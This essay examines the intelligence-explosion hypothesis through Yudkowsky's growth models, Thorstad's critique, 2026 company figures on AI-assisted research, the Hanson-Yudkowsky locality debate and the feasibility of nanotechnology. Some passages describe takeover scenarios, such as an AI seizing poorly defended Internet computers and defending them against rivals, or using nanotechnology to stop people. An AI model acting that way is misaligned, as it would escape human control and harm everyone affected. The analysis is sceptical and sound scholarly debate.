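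In Enrico Fermi's pile, the neutron multiplication factor, *k*, was 1.0006, and the number of neutrons doubled every two minutes until he shut the pile down after 28 minutes. The growth was that slow because 0.6 per cent of the neutrons came from fission products that took time to break down. If the immediate neutrons alone had given a *k* of 1.0006, the number would have doubled every tenth of a second. The same multiplication factor can therefore allow an orderly experiment or cause a disaster, depending on how long each cycle takes.

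Yudkowsky said he was not arguing that intelligence behaves like uranium. He used *k* to describe three possible outcomes.

When *k* is well below 1, the result is an "intelligence fizzle". If the return on an amount of work *w* is only its logarithm, reinvesting that return achieves almost nothing. For *w* = 1,000, the first return is about 6.908, and adding it to *w* raises the next return only to about 6.915. Further rounds hardly change the figure, so more intelligent AI would be possible but not worth building.

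When *k* is slightly above 1, the result is "intelligence combustion". The world economy, which has grown roughly exponentially for decades, may be an example. In this scenario, AI gradually speeds up growth, and people have some time to react. Yudkowsky attributed roughly this view to Hanson, who had not confirmed that the description was fair.

When *k* is well above 1 and the cycles are short, an "intelligence explosion" occurs. The program rewrites its own software or acquires more computers, without waiting for new chip factories.

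The 1998 argument left out the second outcome. By naming it, Yudkowsky turned a supposed dichotomy into a question about the size of a number, and he said that nobody yet understood the design of minds well enough to calculate it. He proposed that each side state which return curves it believed in, so that historical evidence could rule some out. He thought that probably nobody could know when an intelligence explosion would occur.

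His own main evidence was human evolution. *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long to evolve from *Homo erectus* as *Homo erectus* took to evolve from the more apelike *Australopithecus*, so improvements did not seem to be getting exponentially harder to find. He called this summary "incredibly oversimplified" in a footnote. The evolutionary record is decent evidence against the fizzle, at least up to the human level, but much weaker evidence about AI research. Evolution kept changing the same kind of brain by blind trial, and nobody knows whether improvements will get harder to find at a similar rate for human engineers or AI systems.

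*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* uses "generation time" to mean the time it takes to get from one AI system to the better one it helps to build. If every generation takes a fixed time, growth can be extremely fast but can't become vertical, however large the improvements are. If the generation time shrinks towards zero, even improvements of a constant size are enough to make growth vertical.

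For example, if the first generation takes six months and each later one takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many generations would fit into a year. But if no generation can take less than a week, because a new system needs at least that long for training and testing, the AI reaches this limit after five generations and then makes one step a week. That could still be alarmingly fast, but it would give people at other companies and in government regular chances to notice.

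A seed AI that rewrites its own modules would have a much shorter generation time than a system that has to train a new network. The same paper describes growth that is faster than exponential but never becomes infinite in finite time, such as d*A*/d*t* = *A* log *A*, and argues that a finite generation time makes this intermediate growth more likely than earlier models suggested. All of these curves are meant to apply only until the process reaches some limit that the equations leave out.

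### Thorstad's criticism

The most direct philosophical attack on the premise came later, in Thorstad's *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024). Thorstad examined the claim that self-improving AI will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average person, and concluded that its defenders have not adequately supported the assumptions about growth on which it rests. His reasons included that good ideas become harder to find and that a single bottleneck can hold back a whole process.

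One of his targets was Nick Bostrom, the philosopher whose book *Superintelligence* (2014) gave the argument its best-known form. Bostrom treated the growth rate of a system's intelligence as the effort put into improving it divided by its "recalcitrance", or resistance to improvement. He suggested that machine intelligence might have been doubling every 18 months. If human effort was roughly constant, recalcitrance must have halved with each doubling. Once the system supplies the effort itself, effort also rises in proportion to intelligence, so the growth rate becomes proportional to *I* × *I*. This is the earlier equation with *a* = 2, in which intelligence reaches infinity in a finite time.

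*Summary*, an Effective Altruism Forum post that condenses Thorstad's paper, reports his reply that computing power has grown exponentially over the last fifty years, but the intelligence people have obtained from it has grown much more slowly. He takes this to mean that recalcitrance has been rising.

Part of this dispute is about units. If a chess program gains about the same number of rating points each time its hardware doubles in speed, its progress is exponential when measured in computing steps and linear when measured in rating points. Bostrom's doubling and Thorstad's diminishing returns can therefore both accurately describe the same machine. For the second premise, the useful unit is the one that best predicts how much faster the machine can improve AI, and neither hardware speed nor chess ratings was designed to measure that. Changing units can't remove a vertical curve, though,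 because the logarithm of a quantity that goes to infinity also goes to infinity.

Diminishing returns are compatible with an explosion, as the equation with λ and β shows, so this objection can't refute the hypothesis by itself. Thorstad offered it as one of five reasons for scepticism and did not claim that it was a refutation. His conclusion about the burden of proof is hard to dispute for the texts of 1998, in which Yudkowsky asserted increasing returns but never measured them. But a lack of support for one growth rate is not evidence for another, and people who expect a fizzle also need to estimate how quickly the problems get harder.

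### AI speeding up AI research in 2026

AI companies now use their own systems to develop the next ones, so the feedback is measurable in principle. Most published figures come from the companies themselves.

*When AI builds itself* (June 2026), by Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, says that its developers wrote code themselves in the company's first years, began pasting in short pieces from chatbots in 2023, and had coding agents writing and editing entire files from 2025. According to Anthropic figures reported in *RSI Is the New AGI*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, Claude wrote 80 per cent of Anthropic's code, up from less than 5 per cent before Anthropic first released its coding agent, and code output per person had risen eightfold.

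Producing eight times as much code speeds up research by less than eight times. If researchers spend half their time writing code and that half becomes eight times faster, they finish the same research about 1.8 times as fast, and even instantaneous coding could only double their speed. The extra code may also be less valuable than the code people would have bothered to write by hand. Anthropic's figures are good evidence that its staff have handed over a large share of one task, writing code.

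The programmer Simon Willison (2026) reproduces a chart, published by OpenAI, of how much the company's median researcher spent on coding agents each day. The amount was close to zero in February 2026, reached about $150 in June and rose to roughly $600 by late August. Willison guessed that the last rise began when employees got access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. Researchers presumably think the agents are worth using, but the chart doesn't show how much sooner the next model will be ready as a result.

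Neither company's figures show how *r* compares with 1, because a single jump in productivity would look the same in this year's data as the start of an intelligence explosion. If AI makes research 1.8 times as fast, the next model arrives sooner, but the speed-up keeps growing only if that model makes research faster again by enough to offset the harder problems.

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), nine economists try to estimate the strength of this feedback. They avoid "recursive self-improvement" as a technical term because people use it for anything from ordinary tool use to fully autonomous growth. They ask instead about "self-sustaining acceleration", in which AI systems can make progress speed up without any growth in human labour, training hardware or other outside inputs. They also reject the assumption that fully automating AI research is sufficient for this.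 In the invented example of Hanson's model, the AI does all its own research in all three cases, but its progress slows down in one.

Self-sustaining acceleration is close to Yudkowsky's hard takeoff, since neither relies on further human help. But a hard takeoff has to end far above human intelligence, while self-sustaining acceleration could fade at any level of intelligence.

Two of the economists summarized the results in a research note for METR (2026), a nonprofit that measures the abilities of AI systems. They described their estimates of the model's parameters as "very loose" and a first draft. They were least sure how much a more capable AI speeds up researchers' discovery of better algorithms. This is Hanson's 1998 question in a form that data could answer. They listed several reasons why an acceleration might fizzle out, including shortages of data, experiments, and computing power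 for training or running the models. They did not find the evidence for any of these overwhelming, and they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

According to the note, AI companies released much useful data in the preceding six months, and the paper lists further facts that the economists would like them to publish. Until they do, outsiders have to estimate the return on each gain from the figures on code and spending that the companies choose to report.

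## Why one program would outrun all others

Even very fast self-improvement produces a single winner only if the gains stay within one program or project, which is the third premise, locality. Yudkowsky did not hold this view at first, and his original strategy in *The Plan* was to spread the gains as widely as possible.

### From an open industry to a private team

Yudkowsky expected any project that tried to "go it alone" to use up its resources on a few simple algorithms and crude tools for writing its tools. He told the Extropians list that the last program humanity ever had to write would naturally be the largest and most complex. When a reader asked in June 1999 whether he had started building it, he replied that he first had to make sure there was a programming community capable of coding it.

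Yudkowsky modelled his solution on the Web, where small groups had designed the core standards and everyone else had supplied the pages. The Institute would publish the core of an AI, called Aicore, as open-source software, and companies would build products on it, starting with tools that helped programmers find bugs. He believed that information technology took half of all capital spending in the United States, so even modest savings would give companies a reason to adopt the software and improve it. He argued that a good idea attracts new programmers to an open project, but means more work for the same few people in a closed one. He rejected venture capital partly for this reason, since an investor would probably insist on a proprietary design, leaving him with ten paid developers instead of one paid developer and a thousand volunteers.

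Yudkowsky tried to stop companies from monopolizing important discoveries. He especially feared that somebody would patent an algorithm that every mind needs. A US patent lasts twenty years, well past his deadline for building AI before nanotechnological weapons arrived. He proposed a licence he called "patentleft", under which anyone who built on Aicore would have to let open-source projects use whatever they patented as a result. Developers could still keep an algorithm secret, but they couldn't prevent others from reinventing it.

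The Planetary AI Pool would have taken this sharing furthest. A word processor might learn from one user to offer the date and time for each diary entry, then pass the trick to every other word processor. Yudkowsky did not expect the Pool to take off, partly because he feared it would run out of easy gains in two days. He also wrote that its AIs would have no "global intelligence". They would apply vastly more computing power to small adjustments, but with no more intelligence than the best of them had locally.

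Suppose that an improvement requires a mind to understand how memory, planning and perception work together. A million programs that each understand one of these will not find it, however many rules of thumb they exchange. On this view, one mind must combine these abilities before self-improvement can take off, which partly supports the claim that the takeoff would happen within a single program.

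But the argument is weaker against a pool of AIs that can do research than against a pool of word processors. Human scientists don't have a global intelligence either, yet they divide problems up, publish their findings, and make discoveries that none of them could have made alone. A pool of AIs able to explain their ideas to one another could presumably do the same.

Yudkowsky switched to a private team after July 2000 because he had come to think the job was smaller. It would probably take an industry to build a mind that consists mostly of a huge quantity of separately written code and knowledge. But a few people may be enough if the mind depends on a difficult design that they understand and that lets the program do much of the remaining work itself.

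A post to the Extropians list in August 2003 described the same choice. According to the post, believers in seed AI needed an effort on the scale of the Manhattan Project if they thought the AI had to pass some threshold of complexity. That effort might be the Institute or a popular open-source initiative. If they did not believe in thresholds, they needed only enough brains or luck.

In July 2001 a mailing-list member asked why the Institute didn't recruit volunteers through SourceForge, a website for open-source projects. Yudkowsky replied that he used to plan on open-sourcing the AI but had learned that it was the wrong kind of project. Open source works best for something people already understand, he wrote, noting that Linux was not the first version of Unix. An open-source project is also hard to start without a program that already does something impressive, and an AI might need a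 great deal of code before it did anything. A loosely organized group can develop most open-source software, but an AI would probably need a very tightly knit team, especially at first.

The questioner suggested that a high-level design would be enough to divide up the work. Yudkowsky thought that coding a mind would require "continuous creativity and deep understanding" from everyone on the team, and that the problem would grow as they tried to solve it. He was willing to give a well-defined part to a part-time volunteer, but only if the volunteer was a member of a closed-source project.

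These are reasonable views about how to write difficult software, but they give no reason to think that rivals couldn't copy the result. A tightly knit team can publish its finished design or lose an employee who remembers it. Yudkowsky had chosen a private team for other reasons, although it also made locality easier to imagine.

The Singularity Institute took on a more central role. Its long-term purpose, according to the Foresight Institute notice *Singularity Institute receives tax-exempt status*, was to design, develop and teach the seed AI that would become the first transhuman AI. It also said in the notice that it was beginning to promote Friendly AI to other AI projects, so it evidently thought one of them might build a transhuman AI first. The Institute had not rejected open development for good, since in 2008 it helped provide the initial funding for OpenCog, an open-source project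 to build general AI.

The belief in a small team lasted longer. *Lone Genius Bias and Returns on Additional Researchers*, a later online essay, questions why an organization like the Institute should expect to beat Google or the US Department of Defense. It quotes Yudkowsky saying in 2011 that, as far as he could tell, nothing happens when governments try to develop AI, though this might change over the next few decades. Since then, the most capable systems have come from companies with very large computing budgets. This is evidence against a small team winning, but a large company could equally be the single winner.

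### Why the gains would stay in one place

The case for locality in the early texts has three parts. Yudkowsky did not set it out separately, so it has to be put together from his descriptions of how a seed AI would work.

An AI's improvements would fit its own design. Even in *The Plan*, Yudkowsky expected that two modules of the first Aicore might work together only if the developer of at least one had known about the other. The Pool needed a standard format for the same reason. But a seed AI rewrites its architecture, so it has no reason to keep to anyone else's format. The further it moves from its original design, the less useful its new parts are to a program that still uses that design.

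A program would also improve itself faster than rivals could buy or copy its improvements. Suppose it improves itself once an hour, and a rival company needs thirty days to hear of an improvement, work out how it works and build a copy. By then, the program has made 720 more improvements, and the rival has copied something the program stopped using a month ago.

A small lead would widen, because the leading program would use each gain in intelligence to find the next one sooner, while its less intelligent rivals would still be trying to catch up.

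The point about design holds for code, but ideas are easier to copy. A racing team can't fit another team's wing to its own car, but it can see where the wing is and design something similar. The point about speed assumes that the program does not have to wait for outsiders itself. If it needs new chips or an experiment that takes a month, its rivals can use that time to catch up.

### Two projects a month apart

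Imagine two projects, A and B, whose programs follow exactly the same path, with B one month behind. They share nothing. If a program's ability doubles every year, A is ahead by a factor of

2^(1/12) ≈ 1.06.

If program A is a month ahead of program B and ability doubles every year, A is about 6 per cent more capable, a lead B's owners might not notice. If ability doubles every week, a month contains about 4.3 doublings, and A is ahead by a factor of about 20. If it doubles every day, the factor is over a billion. B is a month behind in every case, so a short gap in time does not mean the two programs are close in ability.

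A's lead widens when growth changes from slow to fast. It stays constant while the doubling time stays the same. With weekly doubling, for example, A is 20 times ahead this month and still 20 times ahead next month.

Suppose programs A and B both double in ability every year until they can redesign themselves, and every week after that. A reaches this point a month before B, when it is 6 per cent ahead. During that month A's ability grows about twentyfold, while B's grows by 6 per cent, which is enough for B to start redesigning itself too. From then on both double weekly, and A keeps its twentyfold lead, although it did nothing to hold B back.

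A lead can keep widening if growth is faster than exponential. On the curve from the previous section that becomes vertical at time 2, a program at time 1.9 has an ability of 400. A rival one-tenth of a time unit behind has 100, so the leader has four times its ability. By time 1.99 the leader has reached 40,000 and the rival only about 330, so the ratio has grown to about 120. Small leads therefore widen by themselves only if there are strongly increasing returns or a sudden change of speed that one project reaches first. Very fast improvement is not enough.

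A could be 20 times ahead of B and still be far behind the rest of the world combined. If A starts with a millionth of the rest of the world's research ability, it needs about twenty doublings to match it. At one doubling a year, that takes twenty years, during which the rest of the world would almost certainly advance too. At one doubling a week, it takes less than five months, and B reaches the same point a month later unless A uses that month to stop it. Whether A could stop B depends on its physical power rather than its growth.

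The example assumes no sharing. If B can copy each of A's improvements within a day, A is never more than about 10 per cent ahead, even with weekly doubling.

### Growth as a social process

In the 1998 message that challenged Yudkowsky's growth estimates, Hanson also challenged the idea that growth would be concentrated in a single program. He wrote that "growth is social", and he thought much of the intelligence people had gained over the past hundred thousand years was in their social organization rather than in their heads.

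If he was right, it matters a great deal that the seed AI in his question is isolated. An engineer who designs a telephone uses chips, software, test equipment and published research that she could not have produced in a lifetime. Alone in a room with only her memory, she would be just as intelligent but could no longer make a telephone. A program cut off from other people's work might have the same problem.

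Yudkowsky did not answer this point directly in his reply that day. He came closest when he said that evolution had improved people, whereas a seed AI would improve itself. Hanson replied that cultures improve themselves too, because they can choose to change what adults teach the young, and in that sense they are "as self-enhancing" as anyone could wish.

A week later Yudkowsky wrote that he neither knew nor cared about very rapid growth of the world economy. He expected particular events, such as the creation of a superintelligence with a billion times a human's raw power. The exchange made so little progress on sharing partly because Hanson was asking how a whole civilization improves, while Yudkowsky was describing what would happen inside one machine. Neither had shown how much of a mind's progress comes from outside it, which would have settled whose focus was right.

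### UberTool and Engelbart

Hanson and Yudkowsky returned to the question in a series of blog posts in late 2008, later collected in the book *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). Hanson opened with an imaginary company called UberTool, which has found a set of tools that are unusually good at improving one another. Tool A helps improve B, B helps improve C, and C helps improve A. UberTool might sell a few minor patents, but it keeps its main improvements secret and uses them only to make its own developers more productive. It plans to stay closed until its costs are so low that it can enter and dominate most industries.

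Hanson asked what it would take to convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance. He said that sets of tools sometimes improve one another rapidly, but that these bursts usually end soon. By his count, no more than three in human history had substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy.

His real example was Douglas Engelbart, the American engineer who invented the computer mouse. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to build tools that would help people build better tools. His team worked on this for years, and in 1968 he showed a thousand computer professionals a system with a mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. He had understood how powerful computers could be sooner and in more detail than almost anyone, yet he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and his team dispersed.

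Hanson doubted that traveling forward in time to see modern software would have helped Engelbart much. He argued that useful tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few large ones, and that these usually accumulate across a big community of makers and users. If UberTool is implausible, he asked, why is a small team of AIs taking over the world any more plausible?

Engelbart's story is good evidence that a correct vision and a head start are not enough. It is weaker evidence about a seed AI, because his tools did not make his staff more intelligent. They could edit documents faster, but they still had to think with the same brains. Yudkowsky made this reply in a later chapter, "Engelbart: Insufficiently Recursive". He also asked how Engelbart's case differed from the two times he thought a takeover of the world had succeeded. He explicitly excluded farming and industry from these,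 and his main examples elsewhere in the debate were the origin of life and the human brain.

### What makes a lead grow or shrink

Hanson then listed factors that affect how far the best competitor in any field gets ahead of the rest. The list is the part of the debate most useful for understanding locality because it applies equally to lawnmowers, mobile phones and AIs.

Some of his factors make leads larger. Competitors may start with very different resources, or past wins may make the next win easier. A few crucial design choices may matter more than many small ones. A resource may take little effort to seize and defend relative to its value, which favours whoever gets there first. Laws can stop competitors from sharing what they know.

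Other factors make leads smaller. If firms buy parts from one another, the winner's suppliers also benefit when it succeeds. If information leaks, others copy the best design, which is easier if they already share standards. Firms may own shares in one another, governments may break up a firm that wins too much, and competitors may survive by serving different customers.

Hanson thought history supported optimism. Our form of life seems to have eliminated every trace of any other on Earth, whereas farming and industry gave their early adopters much smaller leads. He attributed the difference mainly to information leaking more easily, helped by shared standards. He therefore recommended that anyone who fears one competitor will dominate the next great innovation encourage leaks and standards.

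Yudkowsky agreed with every factor on the list, which is unusual in their exchanges, and added several of his own.

- Competitors with very different designs will differ more in performance, and may find it harder to use one another's work.
- The faster a competitor can turn its output into new resources or a new design for itself, the further ahead it can get. He called this "recursivity".
- Competitors share more if they have the same values and expect the rewards to be gradual. He thought that this was why Engelbart was more willing to share the mouse with other scientists than rival AI projects would be to cooperate.
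- Many people can use the same good design at once, but only one AI can control a given computer. An AI that took over the poorly defended computers on the Internet could then defend them against other AIs.

Yudkowsky relied mostly on recursivity, cumulative advantage and differences in design, which he thought explained why human brains had taken over and Engelbart had not. Hanson added many of these suggestions to his list, but he wasn't sure what recursivity meant and didn't see why past wins should help an AI more than they help a team of people with good tools.

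The disagreement had become much smaller. Both men accepted that leaks and trade narrow a lead and that fast reinvestment widens it. They disagreed about which effect would be stronger for AIs, and a list of factors can't settle that without their sizes. As the example of A and B roughly shows, one would have to compare the time an improvement takes to leak with the time ability takes to double.

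### Could AIs trade what they learn?

Hanson made his case in "Dreams of Autarky", a chapter that drew on an essay he wrote in 1999. He argued that people who think about the far future habitually imagine autarkic, or self-sufficient, things, such as a space colony, a factory that can make anything or a mind that needs nobody else. Real economies have grown richer as their parts came to depend more on one another.

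Projects that specialize and trade can improve their AIs faster than a self-sufficient project can. Suppose an AI has ten parts that all need improving, and each project can make ten units of progress a month. A self-sufficient project that spreads its effort evenly improves each part by one unit a month. Ten projects that each work on a single part and trade the results improve every part by ten units a month. To keep up, the self-sufficient project has to be ten times as productive as each of them.

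A seed AI might be a hundred times better at research than any of the specialists, in which case it wouldn't need them. But it has to reach that point first, and outside help would be most valuable in the early stages, when it is still less intelligent than its programmers. The calculation also assumes that the ten improved parts fit together, and Yudkowsky concentrated his reply on this assumption.

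"Permitted Possibilities, & Locality", a post of 3 December 2008, argued that it is harder than it sounds for different AIs to trade "cognitive content", meaning what a program has worked out for itself, as distinct from raw data. It gave the example that a developer writing a chess program at the time could buy a database of games but not ready-made chess understanding to plug in. Different programs represented what they knew so differently that it was easier for each one to learn everything again.

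He thought that even two copies of the same program would have trouble sharing what they learned. If both see an apple for the first time, each forms its own internal concept of it, and everything they work out later builds on that concept. They would need a common language to exchange those later thoughts. He made an exception for AIs that share one design and whose makers build them for such exchanges. He added that cheap computing makes exchange less necessary, because a program can take the raw data and do the learning itself. The AIs would therefore produce most of their content themselves, which favours a local takeoff.

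This was quite different from the Planetary AI Pool, in which he had hoped the challenge would be finding two pieces that fit *well*, rather than two that fit at all.

Yudkowsky's chapter "Hard Takeoff", published a day earlier, supports locality in a different way, by arguing that progress comes in sudden insights and windfalls. If so, the first program to find one may be far ahead before any other program finds the same thing. A windfall that others can't share, such as control of many computers, is especially valuable to whoever gets it first. An insight is harder to keep from rivals, because a program that learns a method works has an easier job than the one that discovered it, even if it never sees the code.

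Hanson answered the point about trade on 6 December in "Shared AI Wins". He accepted that AIs had enormous difficulty sharing, but argued that this made reducing the difficulty very valuable. New technologies often begin in many incompatible forms and then settle on common standards, and people who keep odd designs get left behind. AIs that can share what they learn should therefore beat those that can't, since a lone program with a brilliant but incompatible design would be competing against a whole community.

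Developments since 2008 have favored Hanson's view on this question. Developers now routinely reuse cognitive content by downloading a network that someone else has trained and adapting it to a new task. Most leading language models use variations of one published design. A company can also train its model on text answers from another company's model, which transfers some ability even if the two networks have nothing in common internally.

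Yudkowsky's narrower claim has held up better. People usually can't take the part of one network that is good at chemistry and attach it to another, because its numbers mean nothing outside the network that learned them. All of this sharing also depends on somebody releasing a paper, a trained network or access to a model's answers. A project that released nothing would leak much more slowly. UberTool planned to release nothing, and Hanson's best reply was that a company that shuts itself off also loses what it could have learned from others.

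### Leads and lags today

AI companies now compete in public, so outsiders can observe how leads change under ordinary conditions. Three kinds of evidence are relevant, but none comes from a takeoff, so each must be adjusted before it can be applied to one.

Several companies have taken turns having the most capable public model. The more often the leader changes, the less a past win seems to help with the next, and UberTool's plan depends on past wins helping a great deal. Frequent changes also suggest that the top companies are only months apart, but the example of A and B shows why such small gaps are not very reassuring. If the leaders are always a month apart, the race looks wide open when doubling takes a year but has a runaway winner when doubling takes a week. Close competition makes it harder to predict who would speed up first, but it doesn't affect how large an advantage being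 first would bring.

Public releases are also an imperfect guide. In a takeoff, the model that matters is the one a company uses internally, which may be better than the one it sells.

The lag between the best closed models and the best open ones, whose trained networks anyone can download, measures leakage more directly, because it shows roughly how long an ability stays exclusive. A short lag today is evidence that AI development is leaky, and Hanson could fairly cite it. But a lag of three months would put the leader 19 per cent ahead if ability doubled every year, and about 8,000 times ahead if it doubled every week. A short lag would therefore protect against a single winner only if it shrank along with the doubling time.

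The followers' lag might shrink somewhat, because they too would have AI systems, which they could use to study and imitate the leader's work. But some sources of delay don't depend on intelligence. Followers can't copy a model's answers before the public has access to it, and they can't train a replacement without enough computers. If the leader stopped releasing its models when the takeoff began, today's lag would be a poor guide to the lag even in the first few weeks.

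The strongest evidence for concentration is the ownership of computing power. A small number of companies own much of the most advanced AI hardware, which fits Yudkowsky's description of a resource that only one party can use at a time. A new method can spread quickly to many laboratories, but most of them could not afford to run it at full scale, so the number of possible winners is fairly small.

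Suppose the leading company has a fifth of the world's AI computing power and its rivals have the rest. To exceed their combined output, its software has to get more than four times as much out of each chip as theirs does. If efficiency doubles every year and none of the company's advances leak, it needs a lead of more than two years over all its rivals, but if efficiency doubles every week, it needs a little over two weeks.

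## Nanotechnology as deadline and as means of control

*The Plan* bases the fourth premise, that intelligence quickly becomes physical power, on molecular nanotechnology. Yudkowsky expected people to develop nanotechnology soon and destroy themselves with it. He also expected a superintelligence to develop it within days and use it to stop them.

### The deadline

Yudkowsky labelled his current-rate estimates CRNS, short for "Current Rate No Singularity". For nanotechnology, he started from Drexler's forecast of 2015, which *Wired* had printed in 1995. He gave it a 95 per cent chance of arriving between 2002 and 2020, with a midpoint of 2012. He then moved the midpoint to 2010 or earlier because of reports of breakthroughs and large investments. He put AI at 2020 and uploading, the transfer of a human mind to a computer, at 2040.

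These dates explain why he chose AI over uploading. Some people would have preferred the first superintelligence to be a former human, but uploading was harder to speed up than AI and was thirty years behind nanotechnology, whereas AI was ten years behind.

At least one of the dates had little support. In August 1999 a list member called den Otter checked the article that Yudkowsky had cited for uploading in 2040 and couldn't find the date there. Yudkowsky (1999), in *Navigating nano, AI, and uploading (was IA vs AI)*, agreed that the article covered only a wiring diagram of the brain, but said he seemed to recall an estimate of 2040 from somewhere. Five months later he used the same date in *The Plan*.

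In January 1999 Yudkowsky argued more carefully that nanotechnology would lead to war. He wrote that it was far more destructive than nuclear weapons, that a country could develop it with less warning, and that it gave a bigger advantage to whoever struck first. Nuclear deterrence works because each side knows that the other can retaliate. If one side might soon be able to prevent retaliation, its rivals have a reason to attack while they still can. He recommended the analysis in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a draft paper from the University of Maryland, which contrasted self-replicating manufacturing with the stalemate that nuclear weapons had produced.

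Billy Brown, another list member, thought a nuclear war would set industry back by a couple of decades but wouldn't prevent a Singularity. Yudkowsky found this reassuring but doubted that humanity would do better on its second attempt. He guessed that the means to build nanotechnology would recover sooner than the Internet.

The deterrence argument is a good reason to fear any weapon that a country can develop quickly and in secret. But Yudkowsky called the destruction of the world its "logical consequence", and a year later he admitted in *The Plan* that he found the descent into chaos hard to picture. He could find no account of the stages of nanotechnology or how long each would take. If the dangerous abilities arrived over twenty years, governments could respond to the early ones, as they did with nuclear weapons.

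### If nanotechnology came first

In the August 1999 post, Yudkowsky also estimated that the first working nanotechnology would lead to military uses after three months, spacecraft after six months, defences against accidentally released machines after a year, a lunar colony after two years and uploading after four. He thought no defence against deliberate military use would ever exist. His estimates put the weapons before the spacecraft, whereas den Otter expected people to escape into space first.

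*The Plan* therefore suggested designing survival stations in advance, so that some people could leave Earth as soon as nanotechnology made it possible. By December 1999 Yudkowsky thought Drexler had "too much of a head start", and was adding evacuation to his plans.

Yudkowsky had more hope for a "brute-force" seed AI. Programmers would design it beforehand and run it on the first nanocomputers, whose speed would make up for its lack of intelligence. In a March 2000 mailing-list post, he told someone trying to prevent a nanotechnological war that the task was hopeless in the long run (Yudkowsky 2000). He asked them instead to delay the war until at least a couple of years after the invention of nanocomputers, and to speed up that invention as much as possible. For the brute-force approach he wanted 10²¹ operations a second, the speed of Drexler's one-kilogram diamond-rod computer.

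He wanted to outrun nanotechnology but also speed up part of it. Even by his own estimates, the timing was very tight, because he needed two years and expected military uses within three months.

The case for haste also depended on AI being safer than nanotechnology. Yudkowsky accepted that the two had equal destructive power, but he thought an AI could have a conscience. Den Otter replied that a superintelligence was a far more formidable weapon because it could keep inventing new ways to defeat its enemies. Yudkowsky then wondered whether he was being as naive about AI as he thought the nanotechnology company Zyvex was about military uses. If nobody knows how to give an AI a conscience, finishing it before nanotechnology only changes which technology endangers people.

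### Rapid infrastructure

The "rapid infrastructure" of *The Plan* was to come from Drexler's designs. In these designs, a tiny machine presses a reactive molecule against a chosen spot on an object so that a chemical bond forms only there. Repeating this step builds the object to an exact specification.

A single machine of this kind, placing a billion atoms a second, would need about 1.6 million years to build one gram of diamond. The method is useful only with enormous numbers of machines working at once, and the fastest way to get them is for each machine to build copies of itself. A program that starts with almost no equipment could then end up with a great deal of it.

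Yudkowsky's inexpert estimate was that getting from a small basement laboratory to full nanotechnology would take a couple of days, or two weeks at most. This assumes that human researchers lack nanotechnology because they haven't found the right design, and that a mind that found one could build it almost immediately.

Doug Jones, a member of the Extropians list, had questioned this kind of assumption in June 1999. He pointed out that an AI could improve its own software, but that designing and making faster hardware would take time and slow the runaway. Yudkowsky replied that outside laboratories already offered some services remotely or by post, with results in about a week. A program could therefore have experiments done for it, but at a week per round, even his longest estimate of two weeks leaves time for only two rounds.

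The effect of waiting is easy to calculate. Suppose a project needs 100 days of thought and 100 days of experiments, or 200 days in all. If a program thinks *s* times as fast and the experiments take as long as before, the total in days is

100/*s* + 100.

At *s* = 1,000, the thinking takes less than two and a half hours, but the project still takes about 100 days. A program that thinks a million times as fast saves only a couple of hours more. To finish in two days, the program would also have to cut the time spent on experiments by a factor of more than 50.

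More laboratories would help if the experiments were independent. But if the 100 days consist of twenty experiments of five days each, and researchers need the result of one to plan the next, a hundred laboratories finish no sooner than one.

Yudkowsky estimated that human researchers would need about ten years to reach nanotechnology and that a superintelligence would need about two days. He therefore expected greater intelligence to make the work roughly 1,800 times as fast. But if just 1 per cent of those ten years is unavoidable waiting for experiments, equipment and materials, the superintelligence would need more than a month.

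### Drexler, Smalley and the National Academies

The best-known dispute over whether such machines are possible took place between 2001 and 2003. Richard Smalley, a Nobel Prize-winning chemist at Rice University, argued in *Scientific American* that they were impossible. He said that a chemical reaction involves many neighbouring atoms, and there isn't room for enough tiny "fingers" to control them all. He also argued that the atoms would stick to the fingers when they should be released.

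Drexler and his colleagues replied that they had never proposed a finger for every atom. They pointed to the ribosome, which has no fingers yet builds proteins to precise instructions in every living cell. Drexler then wrote two open letters to Smalley.

Drexler and Smalley's last exchange appeared in *Chemical & Engineering News* as *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003). Smalley took up the comparison with biology, arguing that ribosomes and enzymes (the proteins that speed up reactions in cells) need water, so machines like them could not build things such as silicon crystals or steel. Drexler answered that his machines would not use enzymes or water, because they would control reactions by holding the molecules in position. Smalley insisted that pushing two molecules together is not enough to produce the desired reaction.

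Smalley's first argument was weak because it attacked a design that Drexler had not proposed. His last was better because Drexler had an answer in principle but no experiment in which a machine had built anything useful this way. A 2004 article in The New Atlantis claimed that nobody had sustained a scientific case against Drexler's version of nanotechnology. Even if that is true, failing to prove a machine impossible does not show that anyone can build it, let alone in a few days.

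The US National Academies considered the question soon afterwards, in a study Congress had requested of molecular self-assembly, in which molecules assemble themselves through random motion. The National Research Council's *Molecular Self-Assembly* (2006) found that this works for materials and simple devices but has no way of correcting errors. If each part went into place correctly 99.99 per cent of the time, about 37 per cent of objects with 10,000 parts would be perfect, but only one in 22,000 of those with 100,000 parts. Cells and factories avoid this problem by sorting and purifying parts before assembly.

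The committee also looked at the kind of manufacturing Drexler proposed. It found that the technical arguments used accepted science, but that researchers had not demonstrated many of the key ideas in experiments. To make large objects, the machines would have to work very fast, with very few errors and almost perfect energy efficiency, and the committee thought nobody could reliably predict how close they would come. It compared the work to Konstantin Tsiolkovsky's 1903 paper on space travel by rocket, which was right, although the first satellite did not reach orbit until 1957.

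The committee also noted that a computer model can show that a structure would be stable without showing how to build it. Drexler's structures needed tools that nobody could yet build. This is a serious problem for the scenario in *The Plan*, because a superintelligence with a perfect design for an assembler would still have to make the first one with ordinary laboratory instruments.

Drexler's supporters at the Foresight Institute were fairly pleased with the review. The institute's *National Academies nanotechnology report calls for experimentation toward molecular manufacturing* described it as "quite good" by Washington's standards and welcomed its call for experiments.

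Progress since then has been slow. GiveWell's *Risks from atomically precise manufacturing* (2015) found no consensus that the technology was feasible and little explicit academic interest in it, although related fields were active. Open Philanthropy described two possible routes. One uses biological molecules, such as DNA, that fold or assemble into planned shapes. The other uses microscopes to move atoms one at a time, as IBM researchers did to spell out the company's name. Experts disagreed about which was more promising.

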